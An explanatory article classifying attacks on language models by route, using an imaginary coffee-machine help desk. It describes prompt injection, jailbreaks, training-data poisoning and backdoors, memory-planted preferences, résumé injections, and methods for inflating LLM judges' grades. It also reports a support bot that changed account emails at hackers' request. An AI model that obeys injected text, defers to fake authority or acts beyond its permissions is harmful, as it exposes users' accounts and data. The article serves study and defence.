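# Grouping attacks on language models by how they work: bias, misinformation, code injection and policy circumvention

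## What an attack on a language model is

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as do the customer-service bots and coding tools that companies build on the same models.

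An attack on a language model is a deliberate attempt to make the model, or the software around it, do something the people responsible for it did not want, such as printing instructions for a weapon or forwarding someone's emails to a stranger. The attacker usually does this by supplying text, which the model processes like any other text, rather than by breaking into a computer.

### One request, start to finish

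An imaginary company, Brightwell, sells coffee machines and runs an assistant on its help page. A customer writes that her machine leaks and asks for a refund.

Her answer depends partly on how a laboratory trained the model, long before she types. The laboratory first collects training data, much of it from the public web. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens of training data for a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). Training the model to predict the next token produces a base model, which works poorly as a help desk. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that web text contains few examples of an instruction followed by a good answer, so base models do not reliably follow instructions,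 and that they also reproduce the abuse and prejudice in their data.

Alignment training comes next. In the version NIST describes, the model first trains on ideal answers written by people. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The resulting model follows instructions and refuses some requests.

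Brightwell rents this model and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The prompt tells the model to answer questions about coffee machines, refund no more than €100 and never reveal one customer's details to another. A system prompt also affects how often attacks succeed. The customer's message comes after the system prompt. Brightwell's software then searches the product manuals and a public customer forum and adds the passages that match her question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. To find her order, the model writes a database query, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from at that moment. This loop of output, action and new input makes the assistant an agent.

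Finally, the model writes a reply for the customer and a refund command for the payment system. The command matters more for security because the payment system will carry out a bad one without anyone checking it, while a bad reply can mislead one reader. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out more generally that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

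### Who can get in, and where

Carlini and colleagues distinguished a malicious user, who types to the model directly, from a malicious third party, who plants text where an honest user's assistant will read it. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a seller who hides text on a product page so that a shopper's browser assistant will recommend the product. A third group of attackers works further up the supply chain and can act before Brightwell has a help desk.

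| Attacker | What the attacker controls | At Brightwell |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The user message, often over many tries | A customer who wants a refund that the rules forbid |
| Third party | Documents, web pages or emails that the model will read | Anyone with a forum account |
| Supplier of training data | Some of the text that shapes the weights | The owner of a website that the laboratory copied |
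| Supplier of model files or software | The weights themselves, or the code that loads them | Whoever published a tampered copy of a free model |
| Insider | System prompt, logs, settings | An employee with access to the help-desk console |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use a finer division of seven positions, which separates, for instance, a casual user from one who sends many queries and adapts to the replies. They note that one person can hold several positions in turn, starting as a user and then planting a web page for the assistant to retrieve.

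An attacker in the user's position needs no special skill. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media about Meta's support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. Hackers used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the assistant to change the email address on the account. The assistant changed it, and the hackers could then use the new address to pass two-factor authentication. This is almost exactly Brightwell's situation, in which a stranger makes a polite request to a help desk that can alter accounts.

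Third parties also attack language models. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a systematization of research on prompt injection, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 pieces of text planted to take over a model. That is about one per 100,000 addresses, a rate that still matters given how many pages an assistant with a browser opens in a week.

### One stream of tokens

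The third party can influence the model only because the model cannot reliably treat a forum post as text to read rather than as instructions to follow. This is because the software combines Brightwell's system prompt, the customer's message and the forum posts into one long sequence of tokens. The software inserts special markers where one speaker stops and another begins, and Carlini and colleagues observe that a user normally cannot alter them. But the markers are also tokens, and the model runs the same computation over them as over everything else.

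NIST traces many of the security problems of applications built on language models to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it makes the problem look solvable. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the programmer sets the command in advance and the database treats whatever the user types as a value, never as a command. A language model can't enforce this separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a program that a less privileged party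 can manipulate into using its privileges on their behalf.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares published system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the system prompts' vocabulary also occurs in the messages, depending on how the text is cut into tokens. This is about as much overlap as one would expect between any two bodies of ordinary prose. It rules out only the simplest remedy, a list of words that identify instructions. A model could still learn to recognise instructions by word order or by the markers.

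*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes a stronger argument. If a system decides what counts as a command purely from the content of the tokens and the model's own computation, it is making an inference about text that the attacker wrote. The attacker can write whatever text would pass as a command, so no boundary learned in training can be unforgeable. The argument seems right, but it rules out only a guarantee that the boundary will always hold. A model might still fall for such text only once in ten thousand tries, and software outside the model could still keep track of where each passage came from.

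Model makers try to train models to rank text by the authority of its source. Damianakis and Psounis summarize the order in several companies' documents: the trainer's own hard rules come first, then the platform's and the operator's instructions, then the user's, and finally retrieved documents and tool results, which have no authority. The model learns this ranking as a tendency stored in its weights, and some attacks work by formatting a passage from the lowest level to resemble one from the highest.

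### Jailbreak, prompt injection, data poisoning

A **jailbreak** is an attack that makes a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. **Prompt injection** is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user message and d is the data segments, which hold the other material the model reads. Injection is direct when the attacker puts the text in u, and indirect when the attacker puts it in some part of d.

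A customer's message that gets the assistant to ignore the €100 limit is a direct injection. The injection is indirect if the software retrieves a forum post containing a line that tells the assistant to send order histories to an outside address. The customer whose question caused the software to retrieve the post is a victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

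People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and the border between them has been disputed for years. Willison (2024) objected on his blog that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", a wider class that also contains direct injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass of injection or a goal of it. Damianakis and Psounis offer the cleanest test, defining a jailbreak by its target (the model's safety training) and an injection by its method (overriding someone's instructions). By that test, many attacks are both, but either can occur alone. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, since no safety training forbids praising another brand. Coaxing dangerous information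 out of a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, since there are no instructions to override.

**Data poisoning** happens earlier, when the attacker plants material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. According to NIST, this is practical when a publisher distributes a dataset as a list of web addresses, because an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The planted material can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever a certain word or phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model directly and offers it for others to download. NIST cites work in which backdoors of this kind survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

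Many writers also use "poisoning" for attacks on the documents that an assistant retrieves. Limiting the term to training data is more useful because the two problems need very different repairs. Brightwell can delete a bad forum post right away, but it can't fix the weights of a model it rents.

### Counting successes

Researchers compare attacks by **attack success rate**, the share of attempts in a test that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the rate more than the attack does.

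Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried 50 harmful requests on each of three small open models, which makes 150 cases. One of their attacks translated each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back into English. Three judges scored the results:

| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
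|---|---|---|
| Phrase list: any reply without a known refusal phrase counts | 144 | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences between answers | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model that scores refusal, specificity and persuasiveness | 4 | 2.7% |

The gap arose because one of the models often treated the request as text to translate. When Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of its final replies, 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply passes the first judge because it contains no refusal, but it contains no harmful help.

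On another attack, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier counted no successes and the language model counted 56, so the third judge is not necessarily the strict one. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to settle which was right. A judge's verdict can also depend on which prompt it sees with the reply. In *SoK* (2025), a survey and test of jailbreaks and defences, Hong, Wu and colleagues gave one judge the same saved replies twice. It marked 83% to 94% of them harmful when they came with the attack prompt, and 3% to 18% when they came with the original plain request. Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recounts a case in which a rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

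Any success rate should be reported with two further numbers. The first is the number of tries, because many tests count a request as a success if any of several replies passes. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% in 90 tries. The second is the rate with no attack. Ministral-8B, a small open model that Hong and colleagues tested, complied with 55.2% of plainly worded harmful requests but, on average, with only 24.8% once attacks had disguised them. In some cases a model that would answer the plain request failed to decipher the disguised one.

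### Four routes into the help desk

None of the terms so far identifies what an attack relies on to make the model or its system fail. Call that the attack route, and keep it apart from the attacker's goal (a refund, a customer list), from delivery (a chat message, a forum post) and from the search method by which the attacker found the wording. The grouping examined here has four routes, though the list may mix more than one criterion. At Brightwell they look like this:

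- **Exploiting a bias:** a customer signs as a senior manager, and the assistant, which leans towards deferring to apparent authority, approves a claim it would otherwise have questioned.
- **Introducing false information:** someone announces on the forum a ten-year warranty that Brightwell never offered, and the assistant retrieves the post and grants refunds on the strength of it.
- **Getting malicious code written or run:** a customer words an order enquiry so that the database query the assistant writes also fetches other people's records, and the order system runs it.
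- **Circumventing a policy:** a customer wraps a request for another buyer's address in a piece of fiction, and the assistant supplies the address although its system prompt forbids it.

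## What it means to group attacks by route

An attack's route should include only those things it relies on that Brightwell could remove while the assistant still did its job. The customer who signs as a senior manager relies on the model's grasp of English, but the assistant needs that to do its job, so it doesn't count. The model's deference to rank does count, because an assistant that weighed a manager's claim like anyone else's could still handle refunds, and the signature would gain the customer nothing.

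### One attack, changed four ways

Suppose the customer broke his own machine and wants €80 back. He types a claim into the chat window, signs it as a senior manager and gets the money. The sum is under the assistant's €100 limit, so no rule blocks the refund. The top row of the table describes this attack, and each of the other rows changes one thing about it.

| What changes | Goal | Delivery | Search method | Route |
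|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €80 refund | Chat message | Written by hand | Deference to rank (a bias) |
| Goal | **Date of the next sale** | Chat message | Written by hand | Deference to rank |
| Delivery | €80 refund | **Attached letter that the assistant reads** | Written by hand | Deference to rank |
| Search method | €80 refund | Chat message | **Another model drafts 200 signatures and he keeps the best** | Deference to rank |
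| Route | €80 refund | Chat message | Written by hand | **An invented product recall (false information)** |

In the bottom row he leaves out the signature and falsely claims that Brightwell recalled his machine in March. An assistant that didn't defer to rank would still pay if it believed him.

People most often confuse the search method with the route, because they tend to name attacks after the well-known program that found them. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does), describes the usual automated loop. One model writes an attack, another judges the target's reply, and the first revises its wording based on that judgment. The loop could produce a grand signature or an invented recall, depending on what works on the target. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an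 audit of how well benchmarks cover known attacks, makes the same point about Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a program that uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply. The string might be an obfuscation attack, a jailbreak or a prompt injection, so the audit classifies the program and its output separately.

Some combinations are impossible. Gradient search needs a model whose weights the attacker can read, though the string it finds may also work on other models. Code injection cannot work on a system that doesn't run code. The customer cannot get his €80 by circumventing a policy, because no policy forbids it, but he could if he wanted €150, which a policy does forbid. So the four can change separately, but the goal and the system limit which routes are possible.

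### Four names, four criteria

The main objection to the four-route grouping is that it does not sort attacks by route, or by any other single thing:

1. A classification should divide its subject by one criterion.
2. "Bias" names a weakness in the model. "Misinformation" names an input. "Code injection" names a payload, the part of the attacker's material that does the damage. "Policy circumvention" names a defence that the attacker got past.
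3. A weakness, an input, a payload and a defence are answers to different questions, so a single attack can have all of them.
4. The four groups are therefore not alternatives, and putting an attack in one of them does not keep it out of the others.

It is easy to build an attack that fits all four names, which supports the third step. For example, a customer might sign as a manager, cite a recall that never happened, and word the claim so that the assistant's database query also returns another buyer's address, which the system prompt forbids the assistant to reveal.

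The first premise, that classes should be mutually exclusive, is more open to question. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2023) aims for such classes, and they have a practical benefit. If someone reports that 40% of incidents involved misinformation and 30% involved circumvention, a reader can't add the two figures without knowing how many incidents involved both. But overlapping labels do little harm when everyone treats them as tags. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an earlier scheme from the same team that classifies each attack on three separate dimensions: delivery, modality (where code injection is one option) and propagation, which covers attacks that spread like worms. Hong and colleagues similarly put model weaknesses, such as overreliance on user instructions, in a separate taxonomy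 from attacks.

Treating the four names as tags would answer the objection, but an attack would then often have several routes, and the grouping would lose much of its appeal.

Much of the literature makes the same mistake of classifying some attacks by technique and others by objective. Li and Fung, in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, criticize earlier surveys for listing prompt injection and jailbreaking as distinct kinds of attack. They argue that the two "cannot be categorized together" because prompt injection is a technique and jailbreaking is an objective. In one sentence, *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) defines jailbreaking by its aim of bypassing safeguards and prompt injection by the weakness it uses, which is the blurred line between instructions and input.

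Mixed definitions also make counts hard to compare. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* uses "prompt injection" only for instructions that arrive through outside data such as web pages and files, and finds 472 mentions of it in 192 papers. Li and Fung also include text that an attacker types directly into the chat, so they would get a different number from the same papers. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, goes further and describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

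Li and Fung are right about the definitions, but "cannot" is too strong. A team that tags an attack as both an injection and a jailbreak has learned two things about it. Li and Fung's own top-level categories have the same problem. They are attacks through the prompt, attacks during training, misuse by malicious actors, and risks intrinsic to autonomous agents. The first two are points of entry and the third is a purpose, while the fourth includes agents that develop bad goals without an attacker. Li and Fung's chapter on prompts is better because it discusses goals (jailbreaking, or leaking the system prompt), delivery (direct or indirect) and search (manual or automated) under separate headings.

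### Sorting by the repair

The best reply to the objection is to keep the four names but use one criterion for all of them, sorting each attack by the fix that would have stopped it.

| Route | Repair | What Brightwell would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a bias | Correct a skewed judgement | Train the assistant to weigh the same evidence the same way, whoever signs |
| Introducing false information | Check a fact | Look up the warranty in its own records before paying |
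| Getting malicious code written or run | Isolate execution | Pass the order number to the database as a value, never as part of a command |
| Circumventing a policy | Enforce a rule | Have the payment system itself reject refunds above €100 |

To make this exact, let S be the system as it stood, A an attack that succeeded against it, and S + r the same system with repair r added. Then

R(A, S) = { r : A fails against S + r }

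is the set of repairs that would each have been enough alone. If R has exactly one member, the attack has exactly one route. All four groups now answer the same question, which satisfies the first premise.

This works well for some attacks. One example is a customer who claims €80 on the strength of the forum post about a ten-year warranty. Checking Brightwell's records stops him. Correcting the assistant's judgement would not, because a fair reader who had seen only the post would believe it too. Isolation and the refund limit wouldn't stop him either, since no code runs and the refund is within the limit. Another example is an order enquiry worded so that the resulting query erases the order table. Isolation stops this attack, but the other defences don't apply because there is no false claim to check and no rule in Brightwell's system prompt covers deletion.

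But enforcing a rule could count as the repair for any attack. Every attack produces something that the people responsible for the system did not want, and one can always imagine a rule against it, such as a ban on refunds based on forum posts. If imaginary rules counted, every attack would be a policy circumvention and the grouping would have only one class. The test therefore has to count only rules that were in force when the attack arrived. Brightwell had a refund limit but no rule about forum posts, so the false warranty remains a case of false information.

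Attacks that have two possible repairs, such as the fake manager, are harder to group. Brightwell could train the assistant to be less deferential, or it could look the name up in the staff directory. The table at the start lists the signature under bias, but it was also a false statement. A real senior manager with a bad claim would pass the directory check and still get paid, which suggests that deference is the deeper fault. That seems a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but either repair would have stopped this impostor and saved the €80.

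Similarly, isolation stops the query that fetches other people's records, and so does a filter that enforces the existing privacy rule on the assistant's replies. But if the attacker wants to erase records instead, only isolation works.

Some attacks need more than one repair. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a malicious rule in a document enters the assistant's long-term memory. Limiting what untrusted text can cause protects the session in which the assistant reads the document, but in a later session the rule may come back out of memory looking like trusted guidance. Chang and colleagues conclude that stopping such an attack also requires controls on what the assistant may write to memory and reuse. For attacks like this, R can be empty even though two repairs together would work, so a test that adds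 one repair at a time finds no route.

Recent work supports sorting attacks by defence. Chang and colleagues add a dimension to their taxonomy of prompt injection only if moving an attack from one category to another materially changes which defences cover it or what those defences need. Damianakis and Psounis likewise require a distinct defence before they add a class to theirs. But sorting by defence doesn't by itself lead to four groups, and someone with a finer list of defences would distinguish more routes. Chang and colleagues end up with nine dimensions of two categories each, which allows 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The nine benchmarks they examined together leave 13% of even the possible pairs of categories untested.

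A route therefore also belongs to an attack on a particular system, not to a piece of text. Chang and colleagues describe a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is part of what the assistant should summarise, but if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. Similarly, the forum post is merely a lie if the company's software already checks warranties.

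In practice, the main weakness is a lack of evidence about what belongs in R. Researchers can rerun an attack with each repair in place, but after a real incident people usually patch whatever seems to have failed and move on, so they can only guess what each repair would have done.

### Where the four groups come from

No published classification seems to use these four groups, so they are a working grouping, not a standard. Purpura and colleagues divide attacks into four different kinds: prompt-based attacks use wording to get around safeguards, token-based attacks alter characters, encodings or languages, gradient-based attacks exploit access to the weights, and infrastructure attacks tamper with or steal from what surrounds the model, including its training data. They treat bias and misinformation as bad outputs that an attack may provoke. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*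 (2025) lists four others: obfuscation, demonstration (showing the model examples of harmful answers), impersonation, and the exploitation of conflicts between norms.

This grouping has partial precedents. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) lists "Bias and Unfairness Exploitation" as a class of attack, though much of what it discusses under that heading is prejudiced output, whether or not an attacker caused it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) comes closest, sorting jailbreaks into seven families by the main mechanism that gets past the safeguards, such as persuasion, encoding and cognitive overload. However, one of the seven is data poisoning, which is a point of entry rather than a mechanism, so this scheme mixes criteria too.

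The four-route grouping has no published definition, so there is also no published test of whether two people would sort the same attacks the same way. Anyone who uses the grouping for statistics should run such a test first.

### Sorting by what the attacker wants

The established alternative is to sort attacks by the harm they do or the goal behind them. The three long-standing headings in information security are confidentiality (only authorised people can see the information), integrity (it stays accurate and complete) and availability (authorised users can get at it when they need it). Derner and colleagues classify attacks both by these headings and by target, which may be the user, the model or a third party.

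Two of their demonstrations on GPT-4o show how far this departs from sorting by route. In the first, someone adds an instruction to the user's prompt telling the model to answer wrongly, and the model names Lisbon as the capital of Spain. In the second, the added instruction tells the model to put the answer in the middle of a long unrelated text, and the model names the author of *1984* at the end of an essay on dystopian fiction. The first counts as an attack on integrity and the second as an attack on availability, but both succeed because the model obeys an instruction that the user never wrote, and the same repair would stop both. Their classes also overlap, although they were meant to be exclusive, because an attack on a third party can damage any of the three properties.

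*Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks by four objectives: privacy breach, integrity compromise, availability disruption and misuse. Incorrect and biased outputs both count as integrity compromise, while jailbreaks, fraud and malware count as misuse. At Brightwell, the fake signature and the invented recall would probably both be integrity attacks if they led to a wrongful refund. If the customer used the same signature to learn the date of the next sale, it would be a privacy breach.

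"Bias" and "misinformation" change meaning depending on whether attacks are grouped by means or by result, which causes much confusion. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which hidden instructions made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Misinformation was the result of that attack, and indirect prompt injection was the means. In the false warranty example, misinformation is the means of getting a refund.

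Supporters of sorting attacks by goal have a fair point about severity. A security team deciding which of two incidents to handle first needs to know what the attacker wanted, and the route doesn't show that. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) criticizes earlier work for grouping jailbreaks by form or mechanism without linking them to concrete threats, and instead assigns them to classes of cyber-attack such as phishing and privilege escalation.

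Wang and colleagues go further and claim that knowing the objective leads to targeted defences. Their own survey gives reason to doubt this. It lists indirect prompt injection under three objectives: integrity, for the denial of Einstein's prize; availability, for instructions that keep a model busy until it times out; and misuse, for a fake gift-card offer that leads users to a phishing site. It also introduces defences as general measures against various attacks.

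## Attacks that exploit bias

Writers on language-model security use "bias" for three things. Social prejudice is a tendency to describe or treat people differently because of their sex, race, age or religion. A judgement bias is a systematic error in weighing options, such as favouring the first one listed or the longer of two answers. A planted preference is one that an attacker has put in the model's weights or in an assistant's memory.

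| Kind of bias | Who can use it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Social prejudice | Someone who wants hostile text about a group, or who gains from how the model treats one | Propaganda, or more favourable treatment |
| Judgement bias | Anyone whose product, answer or application a model compares with others | A sale, a higher grade, an interview |
| Planted preference | Someone who can write to the training data or the memory | Lasting promotion, or traffic to a fraudulent site |

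*Large language models in 6G security* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists social prejudice among attacks even when no attacker is involved, as does the 2023 survey discussed earlier.

Attacks that involve social prejudice usually aim to produce it rather than exploit it. *Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024) compares the internal activations of a safety-trained model with those of a model without that training. It uses the average difference to steer the safety-trained model away from its trained behaviour as it writes, for instance towards unfavourable text about particular groups. The attack relies on this steering rather than on prejudice, and it requires control of the model's internals. *BiasJailbreak* (2024) comes closer to exploiting prejudice. It attaches words for privileged and marginalised groups to the same harmful request and compares how often the model fails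 to refuse. But it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which can greatly overstate how often the attack works.

Judgement biases are much easier to exploit, since the attacker only has to submit an entry. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), early work on model judges found that they favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers from their own model family. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases and found that even strong newer judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several.

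### How a cue wins a close contest

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop in which a model sees eight products and buys one. They shuffled positions, prices, ratings and badges at random, then fitted a standard model of choice:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Here P(j) is the chance that the model buys product j, and Uⱼ is a score that sums the contributions of the product's features. A cue that adds β to the score multiplies the product's odds by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge had a β of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9 and raises a 10% chance of purchase to 24.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge would raise the same chance to 42.6%.

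The formula also shows when a cue is worth having. A product with a 0.1% chance would reach only about 0.3% with Claude's badge effect. So exploiting a ranking goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker finds out what the model overweights, by trying variants or reading published tests.
2. The attacker gets the entry into contention on the things the model weighs sensibly, such as price.
3. The attacker adds the cue, and the model counts it as if it were evidence of quality.

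The marketplace controls badges and positions, so a seller mostly has to rely on words. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When all the specifications matched, the models recommended the real brand in every one of 670 trials. Chu and Hou then added persuasive copy to an invented brand. With claims of authority, such as a clinical trial, the invented brand beat the real one 73.3% of the time, compared with about 4% with no copy. It won 50.7% of the time with testimonials and 11.6% with warnings of limited stock. The authority claims were worth as much as 0.17 of a star in the product's rating.

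But the clinical evidence was fabricated. A model that looked up the trial would have rejected the claim while remaining just as deferential, so the 73.3% measures belief in false content as well as bias. The unearned preference for a familiar name is a clearer example of bias, but a weak one. An invented brand won half the time with a lead of only about 0.075 stars.

*Incumbent Advantage* also found that authority claims become less effective as more brands use them. When one invented brand used them, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine did, it recovered to 93.8%. Aggressive claims raised the success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 68.8% to 92.5% but cut it against Claude from 55.0% to 8.8%.

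Skincare has no agreed right answer, so it is hard to say how much worse the manipulated choices were. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on choices among papers, products and job applicants where the best option was known, and attached a biasing cue to one of the worse options. Giving a weaker paper a prestigious affiliation cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 95% to 57% and GPT-4o's from 94% to 84%.

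In the hiring task, a fake endorsement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5% when the best applicant met one more criterion than the rest. When the best applicant met two more, accuracy stayed at about 99%. The choice formula predicts this pattern. The smaller differences in this benchmark deserve little weight, though, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on hiring with no cue ranged from 56.5% to 91% between tests.

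Warning the model reduces some biases. A system prompt that told GPT-4o to watch for such cues cut the loss from prestigious affiliations from 10 points to 3.5. But when Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to ignore position, its effect hardly changed.

### One sentence on a résumé

Job applicants can exploit the same weakness without inventing qualifications. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank ten résumés for an IT support job. To a résumé, they added either a sentence calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified or one telling the model to rank the candidate above everyone else.

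| Ten equally qualified applicants, one added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise: average places gained | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Self-praise: share of rounds with a gain | 86.2% | 7.4% |
| Command: average places gained | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Command: share of rounds with a gain | 85.4% | 59.7% |

With ten equal applicants, the average starting rank is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. Self-praise therefore moved DeepSeek's candidate to first place or very close to it almost every time.

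Baxi and colleagues call both the praise and the command prompt injection, but only the command fits the definition used here, because the praise doesn't override anyone's instructions. The results also support separating the two. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the praise but often obeyed the command, so a fix for one would not necessarily fix the other. When half the applicants had ten years of experience and the rest had five, a less experienced applicant ranked by DeepSeek gained 3.0 places with the praise and 6.5 with the command. Again, the advantage shrank as more applicants copied the trick, and with DeepSeek it was close to zero once about 80% of equally qualified applicants had done so.

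Some applicants hide the added text, for example in white letters. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) distinguishes hidden commands from hidden repetitions of keywords from the job advertisement. The repetitions exploit a judgement bias too, since writing "network administration" thirty times doesn't mean the applicant has more experience in it.

### Fooling a model that grades

Laboratories and researchers use language models to grade answers, rank chatbots and choose training data, so anyone who can raise a grade without improving the answer can distort all of these. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built a program called BITE that learns how to do it. BITE starts from a decent answer and has a menu of eight changes of style, such as making the text longer or altering its tone. In each round it picks a change, a helper model rewrites the answer accordingly,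 and the judge grades the result. BITE picks the change b with the highest value of

xᵀθ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

where x is a numerical summary of the question and the current answer. The first term is the gain that BITE expects from change b, given what it has learned so far (θ_b). The second is a bonus for changes it has seldom tried on similar answers, where A_b records past tries and α sets the size of the bonus. BITE is a search method, and the route is the judge's taste for certain styles.

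Yang and colleagues allowed 25 rounds against each of five judges: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Over 65% of the edited answers received a higher grade than the original, typically by one to two points on a nine-point scale. Another model rated most edited answers as over 90% similar in meaning to the originals.

A test on reviews of scientific papers gives an idea of how much of this is bias. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the average grade started at 5.67. It rose to 6.84 with repeated rewriting for clarity, 7.31 with random choices from the menu, and 7.63 with BITE. Ordinary polishing, which might deserve some credit, therefore accounts for 1.17 points of BITE's 1.96-point gain, and learning which choices raise this judge's grades accounts for only 0.32. With o3-mini as the judge, BITE raised the average grade by only 0.24 points on the same test.

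The judges' biases also differ. All five gave higher grades to longer text and to italics, but Gemini and Qwen3 rewarded special characters while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them. Edits tuned to one judge usually failed on another, so the attacker needs many tries at the judge that will give the real grade. A public leaderboard may allow that, but a conference that reviews each paper once would not, unless many conferences shared a reviewing system, as Yang and colleagues imagine. Subtracting the estimated effect of length and headings from each grade, a common defence, barely changed the results.

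### Planting a preference

Some companies try to bias assistants in their own favor. Microsoft (2026) studied web addresses in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to plant a preference in an assistant's memory. Typically, a web page has a button offering an AI summary. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already typed in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

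Microsoft counted attempts but did not give a success rate, and it noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The method is a direct prompt injection because the text arrives in the user message, even though the user didn't write it. The injection creates the bias, and if the assistant stores the instruction, every later recommendation that favours the company relies on that bias. An attack can therefore create a weakness in one session and exploit it in the next.

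A preference planted in one model's training data can spread to another model, because companies often train one model on the outputs of another. In this process, called distillation, a smaller, cheaper "student" learns to imitate a large "teacher" model's answers to questions. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, asked whether an attacker can bias the student without tampering with it directly. Their attacker is a contractor who writes a few of the examples used to train the teacher to follow instructions. The contractor controls nothing else and doesn't know what kind of model the teacher or the student is.

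The teacher in the main experiment, Gemma2-9B, trained on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The student, Gemma2-2B, then learned from 5,000 of the teacher's answers on ten other tasks. The poisoned examples contained good answers with an advertisement for an invented company called Gibble. To make the advertisements subtle, one model wrote them, another scored how biased they looked, and the first revised them to lower the score. The attacker wanted advertisements only in summaries of product reviews in the targeted version, and everywhere in the untargeted version.

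| Version | Poisoned examples | Tasks tested | Teacher's answers with the plug | Student's answers with the plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 25 (0.25%) | Review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Targeted | 25 (0.25%) | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
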